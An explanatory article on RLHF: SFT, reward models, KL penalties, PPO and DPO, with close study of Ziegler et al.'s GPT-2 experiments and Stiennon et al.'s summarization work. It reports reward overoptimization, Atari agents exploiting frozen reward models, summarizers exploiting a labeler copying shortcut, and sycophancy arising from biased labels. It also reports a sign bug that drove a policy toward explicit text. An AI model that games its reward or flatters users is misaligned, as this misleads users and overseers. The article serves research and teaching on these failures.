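# Human Demonstrations and Preference Labels in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

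## How demonstrations and preference labels enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games and applied it to language models in 2019. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its first large-scale training on text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three main post-training methods: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. RLHF makes up most of the training on preferences.

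In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses three human inputs. A prompt is the text a model should respond to. A demonstration is an answer to a prompt that a person has written for the model to imitate. A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Developers pay people, called labelers, to write the demonstrations and give the preference labels. Prompts may come from labelers or from users of an existing product, and they determine which requests the training covers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three separate datasets: prompts with demonstrations, prompts with ranked answers, and prompts alone, which the model answered during reinforcement learning.

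### From a base model to one that answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and generates text by choosing one token after another. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. It continues any text it is given, and whether the continuation answers a question depends on what tends to follow such words in the training text. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly began with George W. Bush, but went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the definition of a common year. The response from Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, ended after giving Bush's name and dates in office.

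Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing answers. Each term of the sum is the penalty for one token. If the model gives the demonstration's next token a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it is 0.11. Base models train on the same formula. What changes is the data, and also that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer requests and does not learn to write them.

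### What "after instruction tuning" can mean

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many instructions with answers, so that the model learns to follow new instructions. Descriptions of RLHF often place it "after instruction tuning", which leaves unclear whether the human demonstrations are part of instruction tuning or come after it. In InstructGPT, they are the instruction-tuning data. Labelers wrote answers to prompts, the team fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on those answers, and preference labels came next. This pipeline therefore has no separate demonstration stage after instruction tuning.

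Other developers made instructions from existing datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that phrase the task as an instruction. A movie review labeled "positive" can become a question about the reviewer's opinion or a request to write a positive review. The team fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture to produce FLAN, and tested it on whole clusters of related tasks held out of training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered performance on tasks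 outside the training set.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) used the same idea to train T0, but collected its templates through an open call to researchers. Thirty-six contributors wrote most of the resulting Public Pool of Prompts, which has 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. T0 trained on part of the pool and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth the size. Many of the answers in both collections come from human labeling, but nobody produced them as examples of how an assistant should reply. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that public datasets favor tasks that an automatic metric can score.

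*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of the human writing with text generated by GPT-3. The team and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks. A program then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and prompted it for new ones, then for inputs and answers to go with them. A filter dropped any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, but their quality was uneven. When a team member checked 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on unseen tasks, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, scored 40.8.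 The similar scores are therefore evidence about substitutes for demonstrations, not about preference labels.

Developers can instruction-tune a model on public or model-generated instructions and then collect human data for RLHF. In such a pipeline, "after instruction tuning" means before any labeler has written or judged an answer for the project.

### From preference labels to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new answer the model writes, but a preference label only records which existing answer a person preferred. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers it predicts people would prefer. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by a layer with one output.

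The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the study of simulated robots and Atari games on which later RLHF builds, liken it to chess ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The reward model trains by making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the pairwise loss

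$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73%. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler chooses the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a four-way version of the loss because its labelers picked the best of four answers. Ouyang and colleagues split longer rankings into pairs.

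The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0, which is one step that uses both kinds of human data.

The formula also implies that labelers hardly ever err when one answer is much better. Christiano and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random. The actual amount of noise can be judged from labeler agreement, which is how often two people given the same answers make the same choice. If agreement is low, even a reward model that fits the labels perfectly may predict the next person's choice badly. Researchers also use such comparisons to evaluate the finished model. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which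 a judge prefers its answer to another model's.

### Training against the score

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy usually starts as the SFT model. No person has to look at these answers, which is a weakness because the reward model has learned from a limited range of text and may give high scores to strange answers outside it. Overoptimization occurs when the policy is trained so hard against the reward model that the scores rise while people judge the answers to be worse.

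The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's answers become less likely under a fixed earlier model, the reference model. The full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Take an answer that the policy is about 400 times as likely to write as the reference model is. The log ratio is 6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.6. If the reward model scored the answer at 1.2, only 0.6 remains, and a plainer answer with a score of 0.9 and a log ratio of 1 comes out ahead at 0.8. (Averaged over the policy's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence the name.)

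The penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable, and it also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues gave it a further job in their experiments on writing style, where labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In InstructGPT, as in Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reference model is the SFT model. Demonstrations thus act twice, by training the starting point and by anchoring the policy to it afterwards. (InstructGPT's final version also mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text.)

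The early RLHF papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize this reward. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely when its reward is higher than a second network predicted, and less likely when it is lower. To keep each update small, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range around 1 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

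As the policy changes, its answers drift away from those that labelers judged, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. One remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning preference labels on answers written by the current version of the model. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by collecting labels throughout reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model at intervals. According to Lambert, practitioners now use "on-policy" more loosely, for labels on answers from the current family of models. Language models can also provide preference labels, which are then called AI feedback.

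Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that best trades score against KL penalty gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, this makes an answer's score equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that all answers to the prompt share. The shared term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the policy can take the reward model's place in the pairwise loss:

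$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69, the value when both answers are equally likely to be preferred. If training brings the chosen answer's log ratio to 4 and the rejected answer's to −6, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled gap is 1 and the loss is again 0.31. DPO still needs a reference model. Where no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues created the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, in effect using half of the preference data as demonstrations.

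### Imitation and comparison

A demonstration shows the model one good answer to copy. The SFT penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. Suppose a demonstration reads "Australia's capital is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6. The penalty is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "Sydney" or to "the", as in "the city of Canberra". Stiennon and colleagues argue more generally that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

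Another worry about supervised fine-tuning is that the model learns to predict each token after words that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own words. After an early slip, it may be in a position that no demonstration covers. Demonstrations also correct some faults only indirectly. For example, careful labelers do not invent references, so imitating them makes invented references less likely only by making other text more likely. Preference labels rank answers that the model itself produced, so a labeler can reject an answer that contains an invented reference, and training then makes that answer less likely. This advantage depends on the labels being at least roughly on-policy, because labels on another model's answers expose that model's mistakes instead.

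Judging is also often easier than writing. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can recognize as done right but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Their example was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons between short video clips. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. They note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging an answer is about as hard as giving one, but that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation. They also observe that imitation requires a demonstrator who already knows how to do the task nearly as well as possible, so it typically does not lead far beyond human performance.

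*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning should work better than fitting the policy directly to the preference data. This is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information that was in the labels, and sampling more answers from the policy adds none. Of the explanations it examines, the best supported is that a rule for judging answers can be simpler, and so easier to learn, than a rule for writing them. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well under some simple rule for judging. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink on tasks where judging takes as much skill as writing.

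Even easy judgments can be wrong. Labelers may favor an answer because it agrees with them, and a model trained on such labels can learn sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Labels are also relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered, and all of them may be incorrect. If all of a base model's answers ramble, labelers can only pick the one that rambles least. A demonstration can supply an answer that the model would almost never have written, which is why the classic recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert writes that unless the model has some basic ability to follow instructions, most of the pipeline cannot run, including the collection of preference labels.

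## Ziegler et al.: training GPT-2 on people's choices between texts

In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per judgment. With 700 judgments, the robots learned their tasks almost as well as they did with the true reward. The Atari agents needed 5,500 judgments, and their results were more mixed. All these agents started from random behavior, without demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent first imitated an expert player, then trained against a reward model learned from comparisons. A program supplied most of these comparisons by looking up the game's score. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time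 needed for a given level of play. Demonstrations helped most in games where random play almost never earns points. In two such games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. In the racing game Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played rather badly.

Ziegler and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, then applied the method to text. They posted their paper on September 18, 2019 and revised it on January 8, 2020. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it had to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset, short for "too long; didn't read") or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Most runs started reinforcement learning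 directly from base GPT-2, so the model learned the task from preference labels without any demonstrations. A few summarization runs started instead from a model fine-tuned on human summaries, and comparing them with the others shows directly what demonstrations change.

### One choice in four

Freelancers working through the data company Scale AI read a passage and four texts the model had written to follow it, then picked the best. In the style tasks, each text was about a sentence long, while summaries could run to 75 tokens. The written instructions were only a few lines long, and for the style tasks the freelancers also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labeled.

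An earlier version of the task asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed. A careless worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy if, for example, most scores were 7 or 8. Christiano and colleagues had also found that it was much easier for people to compare clips of robots consistently than to score them consistently.

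The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2. Its loss extends the pairwise loss to four texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the scores of the four texts and $r_b$ is the score of the one the labeler picked. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimizing that version would push the chosen text's score down. If all four scores are equal, each text has a 25% predicted chance of being picked and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen text has a score of 1.2 and the others 0.2, its predicted chance is 48% and the loss falls to 0.74. With only two texts, the formula is the same as the pairwise loss. One choice among four implies three pairwise preferences, because the labeler preferred the chosen text to each of the others, but it doesn't show how the labeler would rank the other three.

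The policy and the reward model were separate networks. The team tried several times to combine them into one, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. The data was too imbalanced for this to work, with at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and about 2 million texts generated by the policy during reinforcement learning.

PPO then trained the policy against the score minus a KL penalty. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the original program and was written by staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It explains that the code applies the penalty to each token, so PPO can use the size of the divergence at each one, and adds the reward model's score only at the end of the text. Take an answer of three tokens whose log ratios between policy and reference model are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. With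 $\beta = 0.15$, the first two tokens add about 0.05 and 0.01 to the reward, because the policy gives them less probability than the reference model does, and the third lowers it by about 0.10. If the reward model's score is 0.4, the total reward for the answer is about 0.36.

For the style tasks, the program raised $\beta$ when the policy had moved too far from GPT-2 and lowered it when the policy was closer than it needed to be. The target was an average log ratio of 6 for description and 10 for sentiment. At 10, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model as under GPT-2, but the text was still readable. In a trial that used a sentiment classifier as the reward and had no penalty, the output degenerated into strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" For summaries, $\beta$ was fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

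### Style needed few labels

Five thousand choices were enough for the style tasks. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations over the untuned model's in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for description. Doubling or quadrupling the number of labels made little difference. The labelers who made these comparisons came from the same pool whose choices had trained the models, so the win rates measure how well the models learned that pool's taste.

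The samples suggest that the preference was not hard to learn. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a constable at the counter of a police station. Untuned GPT-2 continued with ordinary dialogue. In all three sample continuations from the model tuned for positive sentiment, the constable smiles. GPT-2 could already write such sentences, so training only had to make them more frequent.

Human labels still did better than a ready-made substitute, a classifier that detects positive sentiment in reviews. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained against the classifier in 77% of cases, presumably because a favorable product review differs from a cheerful scene in a novel.

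### Summaries that copied

Each summarization model was trained on up to 60,000 choices. Labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to those of untuned GPT-2 for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. More surprisingly, they also preferred them to the human reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The Reddit references were summaries that users had attached to their own posts, and the news references were highlights that the sites had published with their articles.

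Copying explained the margin. The tuned model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. Labelers slightly preferred an even cruder baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. It beat the 60,000-label model 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

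The model was somewhat selective about what it copied. On news articles, its summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative phrase and a colon. On Reddit, the figures were 28%, and 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting or an "ok". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this skill can't be credited to the labels.

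Extra labels did not bring steady improvement either. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts, and on news it lost narrowly to a model trained on 15,000. Ziegler et al. attribute this to noise, which is plausible, since each version was a single expensive training run.

It is somewhat unclear how reliable the copying result is. Hugging Face reproduced the learning curves of the style tasks almost exactly but had trouble with summarization. Training was slow and brittle, at nearly four days per run, and although the reward rose, the copying behavior was difficult to reproduce. Part of the original data had been lost, so Hugging Face used similar datasets instead. The difficulty in reproducing the copying is weak evidence against the finding, and it is consistent with Ziegler et al.'s remark that training runs varied considerably.

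### Starting from human summaries

In the study's clearest comparison, the team applied the same reinforcement learning, with 60,000 labels, to two versions of GPT-2. One was the base model, and the other was a model they had first fine-tuned on the reference summaries, which served as demonstrations.

One of the measures is ROUGE, a standard automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. One version counts single words, another counts pairs of neighboring words, and a third uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The table below gives the average of the three, along with the other measures. In each cell, the first figure is for Reddit and the second is for news.

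| Model | ROUGE average | Sentences copied | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | How often labelers preferred RL from base GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| SFT on human summaries | 11.9 / 31.1 | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| RL from base GPT-2 | 11.2 / 28.7 | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| SFT on human summaries, then RL | 12.5 / 31.6 | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |

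The model with both kinds of training has the highest ROUGE score, but this is less impressive than it looks. ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, and this model had trained on summaries of that kind, so it was bound to score higher than a model that never saw one. On news, copying the first three sentences of the article also scored 31.6.

The labelers disagreed with the ROUGE scores. For 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, they preferred the model that had seen no human summaries. That model copied whole sentences from the source, and its summaries were also more accurate. When Ziegler et al. checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the source did not support, 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries passed, compared with 11 and 20 for the model that started from demonstrations. Copied sentences usually stay true, but the models fine-tuned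 on human summaries paraphrased badly, swapping names or combining sentences in ways that changed the meaning. The samples are small and the authors did the judging themselves, which they admit made them uneasy, but gaps of 15 and 9 summaries out of 30 are unlikely to be due to chance.

On the same check, the preference labels may have helped the model that began with demonstrations only a little. Its accuracy rose from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

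The experiment cannot establish that the demonstrations did harm, because the demonstrations and the preference labels reflected different standards for a good summary. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the reference summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, so fine-tuning on the reference summaries taught the policy a way of writing that the labelers then voted against. A policy that starts there and is penalized for departing from it will do worse by the labelers' standard than one that is free to copy the source, even if every reference summary is excellent. Something similar had happened in Atari games. When Ibarz and colleagues treated every clip of human play in Breakout as preferable to the agent's early attempts, performance fell, because the human player never used the game's best trick of tunneling behind the wall.

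A model could also learn to summarize without demonstrations. Base GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, which gave reinforcement learning examples of the labelers' favorite behavior to build on. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an agent exploring on its own rarely does anything worth rewarding. The comparison doesn't show which kind of data is better value for money, because the fine-tuned models learned from the full sets of reference summaries, which were much larger than 60,000 and free to the team.

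The comparison shows that a model's starting point can still affect its behavior after reinforcement learning. With the same number of labels, the model that started from base GPT-2 ended up copying 98% of its sentences from news articles, while the one first fine-tuned on human summaries copied 30%. Ziegler et al. explain that GPT-2 sometimes copied, the copies were accurate, and training reinforced them. That is probably right, but it does not explain the difference between the two models, because before reinforcement learning the fine-tuned model copied about as often as base GPT-2 on Reddit and twice as often on news. Fine-tuning may have made the model's summaries more predictable, so that switching to wholesale copying would have been a larger change, but none of the runs tests this.

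### What the labelers were choosing

The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate and redundant summaries but did not mention copying. Accuracy alone might explain why labelers preferred copied text to text GPT-2 made up, but not why they preferred it to the reference summaries, which Ziegler et al. found accurate and better at capturing the overall message. A more likely reason is that copied text was faster to check, since labelers could recognize a copied sentence at a glance but had to read the article closely to check a paraphrase. OpenAI suspected that labelers had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

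To measure label quality, the team sent 5% of all queries to five labelers each. Two of the authors also answered 100 of these queries, all of which used texts from untuned GPT-2. Two people choosing at random among four texts would agree 25% of the time.

| Who agrees with whom | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

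(These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives two of them differently.)

Two authors who had designed the task and were trying to do it honestly still disagreed on nearly four in ten queries, so some of the disagreement came from the task itself. A labeler often had to choose among four summaries that each had some defect. One might be inaccurate, another repetitive, and a third might miss the point, and the instructions did not rank these defects.

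Labelers of Reddit summaries also agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the authors did not follow. For sentiment, they agreed with the authors more often than with each other. The evidence for a shared rule is thin, since the author-labeler figures have a five-point margin of error and untuned GPT-2 rarely copied, but it is consistent with the preference for the first three sentences. It also shows that agreement is a limited measure of quality, because a shortcut that all labelers take makes their labels more consistent, which helps a reward model learn the shortcut.

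Averaging more labels would reduce random error but would not correct for a shortcut that the labelers share. Ziegler and colleagues suggested instead asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. This work is easier to check, because two people may disagree about which problem is worst and still accept that the other has found a real one. A proposed correction would also be a small demonstration, written in response to the model's mistake. OpenAI's next summarization project kept the comparisons and worked on getting better labels.

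### Collecting labels online, offline or in batches

Earlier experiments had given the team a reason to keep people involved throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents against frozen reward models from successful runs. In three games, the agents found ways to raise the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labeling continued during training, people could mark down this behavior soon after it appeared, and the problem did not persist.

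With GPT-2, the benefit of collecting labels online depended on the task. In offline collection, labelers judged only texts from the untuned model. In online collection, they judged texts from the current policy as it trained. For style, the two methods gave similar results. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one about 65% of the time on both datasets, presumably because the tuned summarizer's texts had become so different from GPT-2's. The online model also scored 3 ROUGE points higher on news, though Ziegler et al. warn that much of this could be variation between runs.

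Online data collection was still difficult to run. Labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the texts. A fault in labeling, reward modeling or reinforcement learning stopped the whole process, and the team could hardly examine one part without switching off the others. Quality control suffered most. Scale AI's system mixed in test questions that trusted labelers had already agreed on, and removed workers who did badly on them. But some of a poor worker's labels might already have trained the reward model before the system identified that worker. The test questions also used texts from untuned GPT-2, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed. Ziegler et al. concluded that data quality, made worse by the online setting, was probably what limited their summarization results.

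Ziegler et al. recommended batched collection as a compromise. Labelers judge a batch of texts from the starting model, the reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the fixed reward model. Labelers then judge a new batch from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. This leaves time to check each batch before training on it, and the labeled texts still come from a recent version of the policy. Human labels are expensive, so there are never very many, and retraining the reward model from scratch on all of them takes little compute. Meta later used roughly this method for Llama 2, collecting new labels weekly.

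### The sign error

One training run showed how much depended on a single sign in the code. While reorganizing the program, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Usually such a mistake gives itself away. If the whole reward $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ changes sign, the policy earns more the further it moves from GPT-2, and the output turns to gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals canceled out for the penalty and left only the score upside down:

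$$-\left(r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The KL penalty thus kept the policy's English fluent while the policy searched for whatever labelers liked least. The task was to write text with positive sentiment, and the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. Because the labels identified the worst output as precisely as the best, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

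The authors were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI proposed letting labelers halt a training run, since they see the model's output while the engineers do not. The idea came from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

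## Stiennon et al.: better labels for summarization

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 experiments, an OpenAI team with several of the same members returned to summarization. Stiennon and colleagues treated the earlier result as a labeling failure because the labelers had rated highly summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The team kept the overall method but changed most of its parts. Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four. The team collected labels in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, much as Ziegler et al. had recommended. The main models were GPT-3-style networks with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the larger about nine times the size of the GPT-2 model. Reinforcement learning always started from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries.

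### Demonstrations found on Reddit

The full TL;DR dataset holds about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. These summaries are found demonstrations, meaning that nobody wrote them to train this model. Their quality varied, so the OpenAI team filtered them. It kept forums that a general reader could follow, dropped summaries that began with words like "Edit", and required a length of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short summaries were usually poor. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

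Supervised fine-tuning on these summaries produced the starting policy, which also served as the reference model for the KL penalty. In about 28,000 of the 65,000 comparisons, one of the two options was the Reddit user's own summary, so a labeler could reject text that the model had learned to imitate. Because reinforcement learning needed only the posts, it could use a larger set of 287,790, including many whose summaries had failed the filter.

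### Training the labelers

According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged. New labelers received paid training and, for some pairs, were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered labelers' questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

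The new instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, whereas the 2019 instructions had not ranked defects. Labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story.

On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs. These percentages can't be compared with those from 2019, when labelers chose among four texts, but the gap between the groups can. On Reddit summaries, the 2019 researchers had agreed with each other far more often than with the labelers, and that gap had now disappeared. This is evidence that the labelers had adopted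 the researchers' standard, partly because those who hadn't were dismissed, but not that the standard was right.

The labels were still noisy. Two labelers agreed on 72% of the pairs in the training data. The majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Removing labels that the labelers were unsure of made the reward model less accurate, and removing the less reliable labelers did not help. Random errors seem to have done less damage than the shared misunderstanding of 2019.

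### Results on Reddit posts

The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. To test the models, labelers compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. The 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model had a win rate of 61%, while a supervised model ten times its size reached only 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model won about 70% of the time. These rates are all against the Reddit users' summaries, so they are only indirect evidence that the RLHF models beat the supervised ones.

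Length accounts for some of the advantage. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write close to the length limit. After adjustment for length, the larger model's win rate fell to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. In a separate test, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for that supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries. The references' score shows that they were not a demanding standard, and OpenAI wrote that the models had probably not reached human-level performance.

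Stiennon et al.'s models did not copy wholesale as the GPT-2 models had. By a measure based on pairs of neighboring words, 46% of the larger RLHF model's text matched the post, compared with 49% for its supervised counterpart. We can't attribute all of this to better labels, because the team also changed the model size and the starting point. Ziegler et al. had already found that a model first fine-tuned on human summaries copied far less, even with the old labels. Stiennon et al. did not report a run without supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not separate its effect from that of better labels.

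The gains have held up. In 2024, Hugging Face and academic partners rebuilt the pipeline with open models and also found that results improved with model size, although they used a language model, GPT-3.5, to judge the summaries.

### News articles without news training

The team next used the Reddit-trained models to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

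| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries, then RLHF | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the model trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored below the base model. Training on preferences about Reddit summaries did help, and brought the model close to one trained on news summaries. Part of the improvement again comes from length. Judging by how ratings rose with length within each model, the 48 extra characters in the preference-trained model's summaries account for roughly a fifth to a half of the gap between the two Reddit-trained models. OpenAI also reported that, adjusted for length, the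 RLHF model beat the news references. That claim is weaker because the model almost never wrote summaries as long as the references, so the adjustment had to extrapolate far beyond its actual output.

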